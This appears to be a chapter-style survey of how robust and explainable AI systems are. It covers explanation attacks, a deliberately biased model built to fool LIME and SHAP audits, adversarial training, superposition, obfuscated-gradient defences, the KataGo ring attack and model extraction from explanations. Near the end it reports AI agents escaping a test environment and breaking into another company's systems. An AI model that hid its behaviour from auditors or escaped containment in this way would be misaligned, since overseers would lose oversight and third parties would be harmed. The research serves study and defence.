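*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) describes a doctor who uses a saliency map of a malignant tissue sample to decide where to take a biopsy. Suppose a second image looks identical to the doctor and gets the same diagnosis, but its map highlights a different spot. The doctor might then put the needle in the wrong place because the explanation isn't robust, even though the diagnosis is.

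An ordinary attack searches for a small change that alters the output. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for a small change δ that alters the explanation and leaves the output alone:

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and an unchanged predicted class

Here I(x) is the explanation for picture x, D measures how much two explanations differ, and ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel. The attack takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that increases D. Among the pictures that still get the original label, it keeps the one whose explanation changed most. One version lowers the importance of the pixels that mattered most, another moves the centre of the highlighted area as far as it can, and a third pushes the highlighting into a region the attacker has chosen.

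They tried this on 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly, and could drastically change the maps from all three techniques they tested. Rankings of the most influential training pictures were similarly easy to disturb.

A small change in a model's inputs can reverse a saliency map without changing the model's score. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The simplest kind of saliency map measures how much the score changes when each input changes slightly. At (0.50, 0.51), the score is 0.50 and only x₁ affects it, so the map assigns all the importance to x₁. At (0.51, 0.50), the score is still 0.50, but now only x₂ affects it, so all the importance moves to x₂.

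Both maps are correct. The model's sensitivities change between the two points, and a more accurate map of the same kind would flip too. Ghorbani and colleagues explain their results similarly. A deep network's boundary between classes consists roughly of many flat pieces, and a tiny step near a join between two pieces can change which inputs matter.

Some explanations can change even without an attacker. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) describes a test in which researchers added random noise to pictures of handwritten digits. The network's predicted probability barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably, with LIME's among the worst affected.

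Explanations can also change because the model does. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that an extra 10,000 in income would have been enough. The applicant earns the extra money and reapplies, but the bank has since retrained its model, so the advice no longer holds and the bank rejects the application again. Mishra and colleagues add that explanations also depend on the settings of the explanation method, including the random seed and the number of altered inputs that LIME uses. Users have little guidance on how to choose these settings and usually have no correct explanation to check the result against.

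### Smoother models have steadier explanations

How much explanations vary depends partly on the method. SHAP, one of the most widely used, adds a feature to every combination of the other features and averages the resulting changes in the output. In the two-input example, if an absent feature counts as 0, adding x₁ alone leaves the score at 0, and adding it when x₂ is already present raises the score from 0 to 0.50. SHAP therefore assigns x₁ the average, 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.25 for x₂, and neither value changes between the two points where the saliency map flipped.

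The model matters too. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, proved a direct link between the smoothness of a model and the stability of its explanations. Suppose that moving the input by some distance never changes the model's output by more than L times that distance. Then for two inputs x and x′, the SHAP explanations φ(x) and φ(x′) satisfy

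‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖

where d is the number of features and distance has its ordinary straight-line meaning. In the example, L is 1, d is 2, and the two points are about 0.014 apart, so the explanations can differ by at most 0.04. Khan and colleagues also proved a version for models that are smooth only for most pairs of nearby inputs, and similar results for two other families of methods. In their experiments, making models smoother did make the explanations steadier.

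So a provider can make a system's explanations more stable by making the system more robust. But the theorem applies only if the output score is smooth, which is a stronger condition than a stable label, and its guarantee weakens as the number of features grows. For a colour picture with 150,000 values, 2√d is about 775, so the guarantee allows large changes in the explanation even when the score barely changes. Stability also doesn't show that the reasons are good, since the model that calls every patient healthy has perfectly stable explanations.

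### A biased model that looks harmless

The instability described so far is a by-product of how models work, but a dishonest provider can also deliberately build a model for which explanation methods give misleading results. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagine a company that wants to sell a discriminatory model for parole, bail or credit decisions. Regulators and customers have black-box access to the model and will check it with standard explanation methods before approving it.

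LIME and SHAP explain a model's decisions by testing it on altered versions of real records, many of which look unlike any real person's. A model that can distinguish the altered records from real ones can discriminate against real people while using an innocuous factor to decide the altered cases. The explanation will then show the innocuous factor.

Slack and colleagues built such models for three public data sets, which covered 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and about 1,000 German loan applicants. On real cases, the models based their decisions only on race or, for the loans, only on gender. The researchers report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important in any test case.

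This failure arises from an assumption about robustness. LIME and SHAP correctly describe how a model treats real people only if it treats odd, artificial records the same way, so its behaviour must stay the same under a distribution shift. Slack and colleagues broke that assumption on purpose, but an honestly built model may also behave strangely on records unlike its training data. Its explanations would then partly describe cases that never occur.

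The trick would not hide the discrimination from an auditor who ran the model on real applications and counted the approvals by race, a simpler check that needs no explanations. An auditor with white-box access could also look for the part of the model that separates real records from artificial ones. The result is therefore a reason not to rely on these explanations alone. Researchers are still looking for versions that are harder to fool, as in *SHLIME* (2025).

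### When two features carry the same information

Even with an honest provider and a sound method, rankings of features by importance have a limit that better software cannot remove. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking can have all three of the following properties.

- *Faithful:* if a model relies more on one feature than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
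- *Stable:* the ranking stays the same when developers retrain the model with a different random seed.
- *Complete:* the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

One example is a credit model that uses an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio. These two features are closely related, so the model can get nearly the same information from either.

1. Depending on the random seed, training can produce model A, which relies more on income, or model B, which relies more on the debt ratio.
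2. A complete ranking has to put one of them first. Say it is income.
3. If the ranking is stable, it puts income first for model B as well.
4. But model B relies more on the debt ratio, so the ranking is not faithful to it.

Starting with the debt ratio in step 2 leads to the same contradiction with model A. The only assumption is that training can produce models of both kinds. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

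If a lender retrained a credit model 20 times, SHAP might name income as the main factor in about half of the models and the debt ratio in the other half. The reason the lender gives a rejected applicant would then depend on chance. Caraker and colleagues found unstable factor rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets.

They also calculated how lopsided a single model's ranking should be. For gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, the favoured feature should get 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other feature, where ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ at 0.9, that is about 5.3 times. In their simulations, the trees used the favoured feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often, depending on tree depth, so they treat the formula as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The impossibility proof does not depend on it.

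Giving up completeness avoids this problem. Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models with different seeds, averaging their SHAP values, and reporting a tie where the average does not separate two features. In their tests, this cut the rate at which feature pairs changed order to below 1%.

However, the averaged ranking may be the wrong one for judging whether a system is robust. Suppose income and debt ratio are both converted to scores from 0 to 1, with higher being safer, and the two scores are equal for every past applicant. Model A computes 0.9 × income + 0.1 × debt ratio, and model B computes 0.1 × income + 0.9 × debt ratio. The two models agree on every past applicant, so no test on past data can distinguish them. If the economy then changes and a new applicant has an income score of 0.5 and a debt ratio score of 1, model A gives 0.55 and model B gives 0.95.

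With the faithful ranking, the bank would have known to worry about a fall in incomes if it used model A and a rise in debts if it used model B. The average over many models shows a tie between income and debt, which accurately describes the training procedure but not the one model the bank uses. The bank would also need a new faithful ranking every time it retrained the model, because a domain expert's approval of model A's reasons does not apply to model B.

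Caraker and colleagues think that Article 13(3)(b)(ii) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to disclose this instability. That reading seems too broad, because the provision covers circumstances that may affect a system's accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, and retraining can reverse a ranking without measurably changing any of them.

### Criteria for explanations that deserve trust

Huang and Marques-Silva compute proofs that their explanations hold under small changes to one input, but most explanations have neither a proof nor a known correct answer to check them against. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose checking explanations for consistency instead, as scientists do when they repeat a measurement with a different instrument. If several methods prone to different errors give the same result, it is less likely to be an artefact of one of them.

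Schuster and Boge's first criterion, explanation method robustness, applies to each method separately, and their second, explanatory robustness, applies to several methods together. Each criterion has one condition for when explanations should agree and a second for when they should differ. The second condition rules out, for example, a method that always highlights the middle of the picture, which would be consistent but useless. The first three failures in the table are Schuster and Boge's examples, and the last follows from Slack and colleagues' experiment.

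| Criterion | Condition | A known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation method robustness | Similar cases or models get similar explanations | Adding a constant to every input changes several kinds of saliency map, though the prediction is identical |
| Explanation method robustness | Different cases or models get different explanations | Many saliency maps look much the same for a trained network and for an untrained one with random weights |
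| Explanatory robustness | Different methods agree about the same case or model | In some studies, SHAP and LIME rarely agree |
| Explanatory robustness | Different methods do not agree where the explanations ought to differ | SHAP and LIME can both give a racist model the explanation that a fair one would get |

Schuster and Boge want every method to pass the first criterion before anyone compares it with others. They consider both criteria necessary, but passing them doesn't prove an explanation correct, since consistent explanations can still be wrong. They offer no experiments of their own, and nobody has yet measured how often explanations that pass both criteria are correct.

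Agreement between explanation methods is good evidence for an explanation only if the methods fail for different reasons. Schuster and Boge name SHAP and LIME as methods with different sources of error, but both rely on altered inputs, which is why the same attack can fool both. An auditor would learn more by comparing LIME with a method that uses the network's weights.

It is also difficult to decide which models count as similar. Schuster and Boge suggest comparing models mainly by their outputs. By that measure the two credit models are practically identical, so a method would fail the first condition if it correctly reported their different reasons, and pass if it gave both the same wrong reasons. They also allow for measures that consider how a model is built, which an auditor would probably need when features are correlated.

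### Training a network to resist attacks

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network robust to adversarial examples. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, gives the procedure in two formulas. The first finds the most damaging version x† of a training input x with correct label y:

x† = the x′ within distance ε of x that maximises the loss ℒ(θ; x′, y)

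The loss measures how wrong the network is, and θ stands for its weights. The second formula adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the damaged inputs:

new θ = θ − λ × (average of ∇ℒ(θ; x†, y) over a batch of examples)

Here λ is the size of the step, and ∇ℒ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For the congestion camera, the training program would take a picture of a quiet street, find the tiny pixel changes that push the network hardest towards "congested", and train the network to call the altered picture quiet. The program has to repeat the search after every adjustment to the network, because different pixel changes now affect it most. Networks trained this way usually become less accurate on ordinary inputs, and Cresswell notes that their accuracy also varies more between classes.

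Researchers noticed early that robustness also changes a network's saliency maps. According to *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019), an ordinary network's map usually bears little relation to the picture, while a robust network's map shows the shapes in it. The paper holds that this is a general property of highly robust networks, not just a side effect of one training method.

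A well-known idea about adversarial examples may explain why. Ordinary networks use many faint patterns that people cannot see. These patterns help predict the label, but a small change to the picture can erase or reverse them. Adversarial training makes them unreliable, so the network has to rely on patterns that survive small changes, and in a picture those tend to be ones people can see.

A feature that people can see may still be the wrong one for a network to rely on. Headlights at dusk and the side marker on a chest X-ray remain plainly visible after any small change to the pixels, so adversarial training would not stop a network from using them. The training might well make such a shortcut easier to spot in a saliency map, but somebody would still have to look at the map and recognise the problem.

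### Features that share space

Since about 2022, researchers have been investigating a deeper explanation of why robust networks look more understandable. It builds on superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

Suppose one layer of the camera's network has 20 units, and the network has a use for 100 features, such as wet asphalt, bicycles and brake lights. The activity of the 20 units is a point in a space of 20 dimensions, and each feature is a direction in that space. Only 20 directions can all be at right angles to one another, so some of the 100 have to overlap. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

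aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where aⱼ is the true strength of feature j, the sum runs over all the other features, and vⱼ · vᵢ is the overlap between two directions. The second term is called interference. Most pictures contain only a few of the features, so most of the aᵢ are zero and the interference is small.

An attacker can increase the interference between features in superposition. Suppose 50 other features each overlap with "brake lights" by 0.1. In a picture with no brake lights, a change that raises each of those features by only 0.1 produces a false brake-light signal of 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, half the strength of a real one. Superposition also makes the network hard to inspect, because a single unit takes part in many unrelated features.

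If this account is right, opacity and vulnerability to attack have a common cause, and removing it would improve both transparency and robustness. The two requirements would then partly overlap, at least where they concern inspecting neural networks and defending them against attack. Four recent papers offer evidence on whether the account is right. Much of that evidence comes from toy models, which are tiny networks trained on artificial data whose features the researchers know because they designed them.

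### Does superposition cause adversarial examples?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 units and then tries to reconstruct them. The network stores more features when they are rarer, so they controlled superposition by changing how rare the features were. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack. In the reverse experiment, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and features overlapped twice as much on average in the ordinary network they examined as in its robust counterpart.

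In a real image network, ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only how robustness affects superposition, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition there. They compared versions that other researchers had trained to different levels of robustness. Since nobody can count the features of such a network directly, they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The more robust the network, the more accurate this description was, which they take as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack made 351 features active in the last stage, compared with 126 for untouched pictures.

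Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one. The first claim is well supported for the toy models. For ResNet18, it depends on whether a more accurate description means less superposition, and they say only that they cannot think of another explanation.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more limited claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. In their toy model, a network has to tell several classes apart after compressing its input into a few dimensions. They used the overlaps between features to calculate which change to the input would do the most damage, and an attack program found changes that closely matched the calculation. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stopped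 using superposition, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

They also offer an explanation for why an attack designed for one network often works on another. In the toy model, 98% of attacks transferred between separately trained networks when artificial data forced the networks into the same arrangement of features, compared with only 5% when the data left the arrangement free.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers whose last step had to pass through a narrow layer. When ten classes were squeezed into two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted the pattern of the attacks with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on those networks, so they must have exploited something other than overlap in the last layer, and removing superposition there would not have made the classifier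 safe.

### Do robust networks store fewer features?

If superposition were the whole story, adversarial training would always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it does not. They too used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly a layer spreads its activity over the features. If pᵢ is the share of the activity that belongs to feature i, the effective number of features is

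F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one takes 70% and the others 10% each, F is about 2.6, because the network mostly uses one feature. Dividing F by the number of units gives the amount of superposition.

Bereska and colleagues trained small image networks against attacks of increasing strength. On tasks with two classes, the networks became more robust and their number of features rose, in some cases doubling. With ten classes, the number of features tended to fall, by up to 60%. The narrowest networks lost features on every task, while the widest gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the late layers grew up to fourfold. This growth disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width.

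Bereska and colleagues interpret their results to mean that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one with too little capacity has to discard some. This may reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose models probably had too little capacity. The toy model had to fit 100 features into 20 units, and the ResNet18 had to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object. The two teams also measured different things, and neither measured superposition itself. Bereska and colleagues consider their counts good for comparing networks but not literal numbers of features, and they report several patterns that they cannot explain.

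In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) examined which features a network discards, using a toy model with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. The strong features were 30 times as large. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings tested. After ordinary training, it had dropped none at two of those settings. This fits the idea that robust networks drop weak features, so fewer features have to share the network's space.

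The experiment's setup makes this result less surprising. The attacks could change an input by a tenth of its average size, which is roughly 1 with the features Elimadi chose, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker could therefore easily erase or fake any weak feature, so keeping these features would not have helped a network trained against such attacks. Real features do not fall into two such clearly separated groups. Elimadi also left out the settings where the two kinds of training would not be expected to differ in this way, and notes that the idea still needs testing on real networks.

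| Work | Results from toy models | Results from image networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis | Superposition makes attacks easier, and adversarial training reduces superposition | More robust versions of ResNet18 are easier to describe with a few features |
| Stevinson and colleagues | Attacks follow the overlaps between features, and fail when there are none | Attacks follow the overlaps when the last layer is narrow, but also succeed when it is not |
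| Bereska and colleagues | Used only to check the method of measurement | Adversarial training adds features on easy tasks or in wide networks, and removes them on hard tasks or in narrow ones |
| Elimadi | Adversarial training removes the weak features | None |

None of the four papers tested whether people understand the robust networks better. If robust networks were easier to understand only because they had fewer features, the ones that gained features should be harder to understand, but nobody has checked whether they are. Bereska and colleagues raise the possibility that robust training replaces meaningless shortcuts with a larger number of features that people can recognise. In that case, the number of features would be a poor measure of transparency.

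### Beyond pictures

Nearly all the evidence that robust networks make more sense to people comes from images, and there is reason to think the finding does not extend much further. Cresswell's survey examines how improving fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability or the measurement of uncertainty can damage one of the others. It reports that in other kinds of data, robust features do not line up with the patterns people perceive as they do in images, so adversarial training can make a model's behaviour harder to explain and its explanations less faithful to what it does.

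The likely reason is that in a picture, "a small change" means one that people do not notice, so a network trained to ignore such changes becomes a little more like a human viewer. Bank records have no equivalent of an unnoticeable change. If adversarial training taught the credit model to ignore changes of up to 5% in every column, the model would keep the numerically large features, and a loan officer might not find them more meaningful than the ones it dropped. With medical data, the training could even make a model ignore something important, such as the difference between a normal temperature and a fever.

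Cresswell found a harmful interaction in both directions for all ten pairs of properties, so a provider cannot assume that a gain in robustness will bring a gain in transparency. The survey covered only harmful interactions, however, so it does not show that harm is the usual outcome. Cresswell advises developers who improve one property to measure the effect on all the others. For the credit model, that would mean checking before and after adversarial training how well its explanations predict its output when an applicant's income or debts change.

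## Does revealing how a system works make it easier or harder to attack?

Besides training a network to resist attacks, a provider can try to keep attackers from learning how it works. This secrecy conflicts with transparency. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) lists the conflict among ten interactions between the qualities that AI principles usually include. According to the paper, details of a network's architecture, training procedure and data can help someone design an attack on it or identify people whose records were in the data, but an opaque system may only look harder to exploit. Critics call such protection "security through obscurity", and software engineers have long argued over whether closed programs are safer than open ones.

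Transparency conflicts with robustness only where somebody wants the system to fail. Publishing the drawings of Nusser's airbag would not have made any car less safe, because hardly anybody plans a crash around them. But a drawing of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's airport scanner that helps an engineer notice a blind spot would help a smuggler just as much.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a requirement now called Kerckhoffs's principle. An army cannot hide a method that thousands of soldiers use, but it can change a key in minutes. Modern cryptographers therefore publish their algorithms and invite others to break them. A cipher that has survived twenty years of expert attacks deserves more trust than one that no outsider has seen.

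In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) accept that a provider who claims to have made a neural network robust may keep some things secret, such as the weights. But they think a convincing claim must at least allow the attacker to know the architecture and the training algorithm, and to send inputs to the network.

The analogy with ciphers is imperfect because a neural network has no key. Its weights come closest, but they are learned from data rather than chosen at random, and networks trained on similar data often have similar weaknesses. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, by first developing attacks on an openly available model. Keeping weights secret therefore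 protects a model less than keeping a key secret protects a cipher.

Weights are also much harder to replace than a key. A provider that runs a flawed model on its own computers can replace it as soon as it has a better one. If the provider has released the weights, every downloaded copy keeps the flaw. The provider can publish a new version, but it cannot make anyone install it or stop an attacker from studying the old one.

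Cryptographers can also be open about their designs because they know how to make ciphers that stay secure when the design is public. If nobody knows how to repair a network's flaw, publishing the details mainly helps attackers, at least in the short run. The strength of this objection depends on what happens when outsiders examine real systems and developers try to repair them.

### Defences that only looked robust

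Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine methods for protecting image classifiers, all from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The papers argued that the methods worked even against an attacker with full access to the network and the defence. Seven of the nine relied on hiding the network's gradient. New attacks, designed with knowledge of each method, defeated six of these seven completely and one partially.

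The gradient shows how the network's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Attack programs use it to alter the image step by step until the network gives a wrong answer. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the network receives it. Raising a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 then has no effect, since both values become 0.5. The gradient is zero, so the attack program has no direction to follow. But raising the pixel to 0.56 changes the rounded value to 0.6, and the network itself is as easy to fool as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient for the network alone and follow that instead, because rounding hardly changes the picture.

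Other methods hid the gradient by changing the picture at random, or by adding so many steps of calculation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. The designers' attack programs failed because the gradient was hidden, and the designers took the failures as evidence of robustness. The table gives four examples, which are not comparable because the data sets and permitted changes differ.

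| Method | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse coding of pixel values | 50% | 0% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the picture | Over 60% for the best versions | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% |
| Cleaning the picture with a second network | 46% | 9% |

The two methods that did not hide the gradient were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either method's robustness below what its designers had claimed. The better one still classified 47% of the attacked pictures correctly. Adding the coarse coding to adversarial training had seemed to raise accuracy under attack to 80%, but the new attack reduced it to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone.

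Of these methods, the random ones most resemble a cipher with a key, because the network made new random choices for every picture and the attacker could not know them in advance. The cropping method's designers considered this secrecy particularly important. The secrecy did not help, because an attacker can look for a change to the picture that fools the network under most of the possible choices, without knowing which ones the network will make.

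The adversarial examples had existed all along, so full knowledge of the defences corrected a false belief about these networks without making them weaker. But openness alone would not have been enough. The designers had complete access to their own work and missed the problem, and outsiders found it by trying to break the methods. Published code made that easier, and four of the nine papers had complete code available when Athalye and colleagues wrote.

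Published test results can also contain warning signs that readers can spot without running an attack. An attack that may change a picture without limit should always succeed, because it can replace the picture with another. If it does not, the attack program is failing and its results are weak evidence of robustness. Another warning sign is when random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses.

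According to *Position* (2025), defences still tend to answer particular attacks and then fail against others.

### KataGo

The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. Its developer published it in 2019, and anyone can download it. Many professionals and enthusiasts have trained with it. Even so, Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a simple way to beat it that, to their knowledge, nobody had used before (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

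Researchers trained a second program solely to defeat KataGo by having it play against a fixed copy, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacking program did not read KataGo's weights, but it could run the network on any position. KataGo's public archive of earlier, weaker versions also provided easier opponents to start with. Openness therefore helped mainly by giving the researchers unlimited practice rather than by showing them how the network worked.

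Their first attacking program got KataGo to end the game too early, and a simple rule prevented this. The next one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacking program otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

KataGo is stronger when it examines more positions before each move. The attacking program won every game when KataGo did not look ahead, 97% when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, and 72% when it examined ten million, which can take more than an hour per move. At 4,000 positions per move, KataGo is stronger than the best humans. A Go expert on the research team learned the program's strategy from the game records and then won over 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot, without help from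 a computer.

The attack on KataGo supports both sides of the argument about secrecy. Free access to KataGo made the attack possible, but a secret program might not have been safe either, because the same trick works against other Go programs. The attacking program won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs, but humans who understood the trick have beaten both. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on an open system and use it on a closed one. Three years of ordinary play had not exposed the flaw, because people had no reason to try such a strange and otherwise bad strategy.

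Repairing the flaw was much harder than finding it. KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022, and the original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacking program further, and it won again with a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and also trained their own version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair.

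| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Win rate of a newly trained ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Researchers' version after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |

The last attack in the table took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the version it defeated. Another attacking program won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move, using a trick that did not involve a ring. Ring attacks also beat a Go program that Tseng and colleagues built on a different type of neural network.

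The repairs stopped known attacks, and new attacks generally won less often when KataGo examined more positions. But KataGo did not reliably learn to avoid the ring from thousands of examples, while a beginner can learn this from a short explanation. The 2022 version still has the original flaw, which affects anyone who still uses it.

Repairs to ordinary software can fail in a similar way. In the 2026 study *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, AI agents attacked programs while other agents repaired them. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code, in one case after reading the repair. The rounds took place within continuing sessions, so they are not independent trials.

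### Explanations that reveal the model

A provider that keeps its weights secret can still give them away through explanations. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the model's score, with one number for each input. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, point out that for a linear model

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

this list is (w₁, w₂, …, w_d), which is the entire model. Suppose a bank's model adds 3 points for every thousand of income and subtracts 2 for every thousand of debt. A single explanation of this kind contains the numbers 3 and −2, and anyone who has it can calculate every other applicant's score. An outsider who saw only scores would need one query for each input, so a model with 46 inputs would take 46 queries instead of one.

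Larger models take more queries to copy, but explanations still greatly reduce the number. Milli and colleagues proved that a network with d inputs and one layer of h units can be copied with about h log h gradient queries under certain assumptions, while copying it from outputs alone takes at least about d × h queries. With 1,000 inputs and 100 units, that is roughly 500 queries against 100,000, ignoring constant factors. In one of their experiments with handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after ten gradient queries, while reaching the same accuracy from labels took 1,000 queries.

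Advice to rejected applicants can also reveal a model. If a bank tells an applicant how much more income would have been enough, it discloses a point close to the boundary between approval and rejection. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) used such advice to build faithful copies of models. On one public data set, a copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) shows that a small number of well-chosen queries can recover the exact weights of a linear model.

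In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of such attacks and found no type of explanation that is always unsafe. For example, LIME and SHAP explanations of individual pixels contained too little information for one attack to copy an image model. Other attacks needed millions of queries, which a provider could notice and block. But withholding explanations is not a complete defence, because an attacker can sometimes calculate them from the model's outputs. Limiting queries also offers no protection if the provider publishes a simplified model as a general explanation, because the attacker already has that entire model.

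A stolen copy of a system threatens robustness because an attacker can practise on it in private, as Wang and colleagues did with their own copy of KataGo. But an attack that works on the copy may not work on the original. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy model, the share of attacks that carried over from one network to another varied widely.

### What an auditor needs to see

Auditors often have too little information about the systems they test. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access to a system's outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit, because the auditor cannot test every input and has to guess which ones matter. With access to the weights, an auditor can calculate gradients and search for failures directly. A black-box auditor also cannot test a model separately from the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model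 refused or a filter blocked an answer the model would have given.

Access to a model's internals can also provide better evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues consider a language model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor can only check for this by trying many conversations. If a white-box auditor found that nothing in the model's internal activity distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats them alike. The strength of that evidence would still depend on how well the auditor's tools could detect the distinction.

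Documents and data also help auditors decide what to test. An auditor who knew where DeGrave and colleagues' chest X-rays came from could have suspected shortcuts before running the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. It also lists advantages of using only black-box tests when they are enough to answer the audit's question. They work on any kind of model, measure what the system does, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs that deeper access.

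In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure this. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, and varied the auditors' size, how much of the audited model they could see, and how many queries they could make.

| Task | Audited models | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and larger auditing networks |
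| Detect when a developer reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's inner layers |
| Detect lies | Four large language models | Access to one inner layer, with modest gains from queries and size |

When the auditing networks were tested on kinds of lies absent from their training data, more access did not always improve the results. Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with more data and computing power, so auditors and companies can negotiate over all three. None of the three tasks involved searching for inputs that make a model fail, so the experiment does not settle how much access a robustness audit needs. It does suggest that black-box access is least adequate where the developer might cheat.

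### Everyone or a trusted examiner

Companies object that deeper access could leak trade secrets or help people misuse a model. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries have solved similar problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. AI auditors can test a model through a remote connection that does not let them copy its weights, or work in a secure room at the company. Contracts can require confidentiality, as in financial auditing, and rules can prevent conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. But auditors may work for several companies, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that they could unintentionally carry know-how from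 one to another.

These safeguards let a provider disclose details to an examiner without disclosing them to everyone, the compromise that Sanderson and colleagues prefer. If a provider publishes everything, any competent person can check its claims, including critics it would never have invited, but attackers can read the same material and the provider cannot take it back. If only an examiner sees the details, attackers learn much less, but the public has to trust that the examiner is competent, independent and free to report what they find.

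A provider can disclose some facts and withhold others. Under the AI Act, Alder must warn the city that its camera performs poorly in snow, but this warning is of limited use to an attacker, who cannot control the weather. Revealing a printed pattern that makes the congestion camera report a jam would be riskier, because any resident with a printer could use it. The provider could show the pattern only to an examiner, who could publish how long it took to find such a pattern and whether the repair withstood a new search.

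The companies that build the most advanced models have mostly decided for themselves what outsiders may see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported in January that outside access was often limited to black-box testing and depended on the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues describe the limits on outside access after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI was allowed to remove non-public information from their report.

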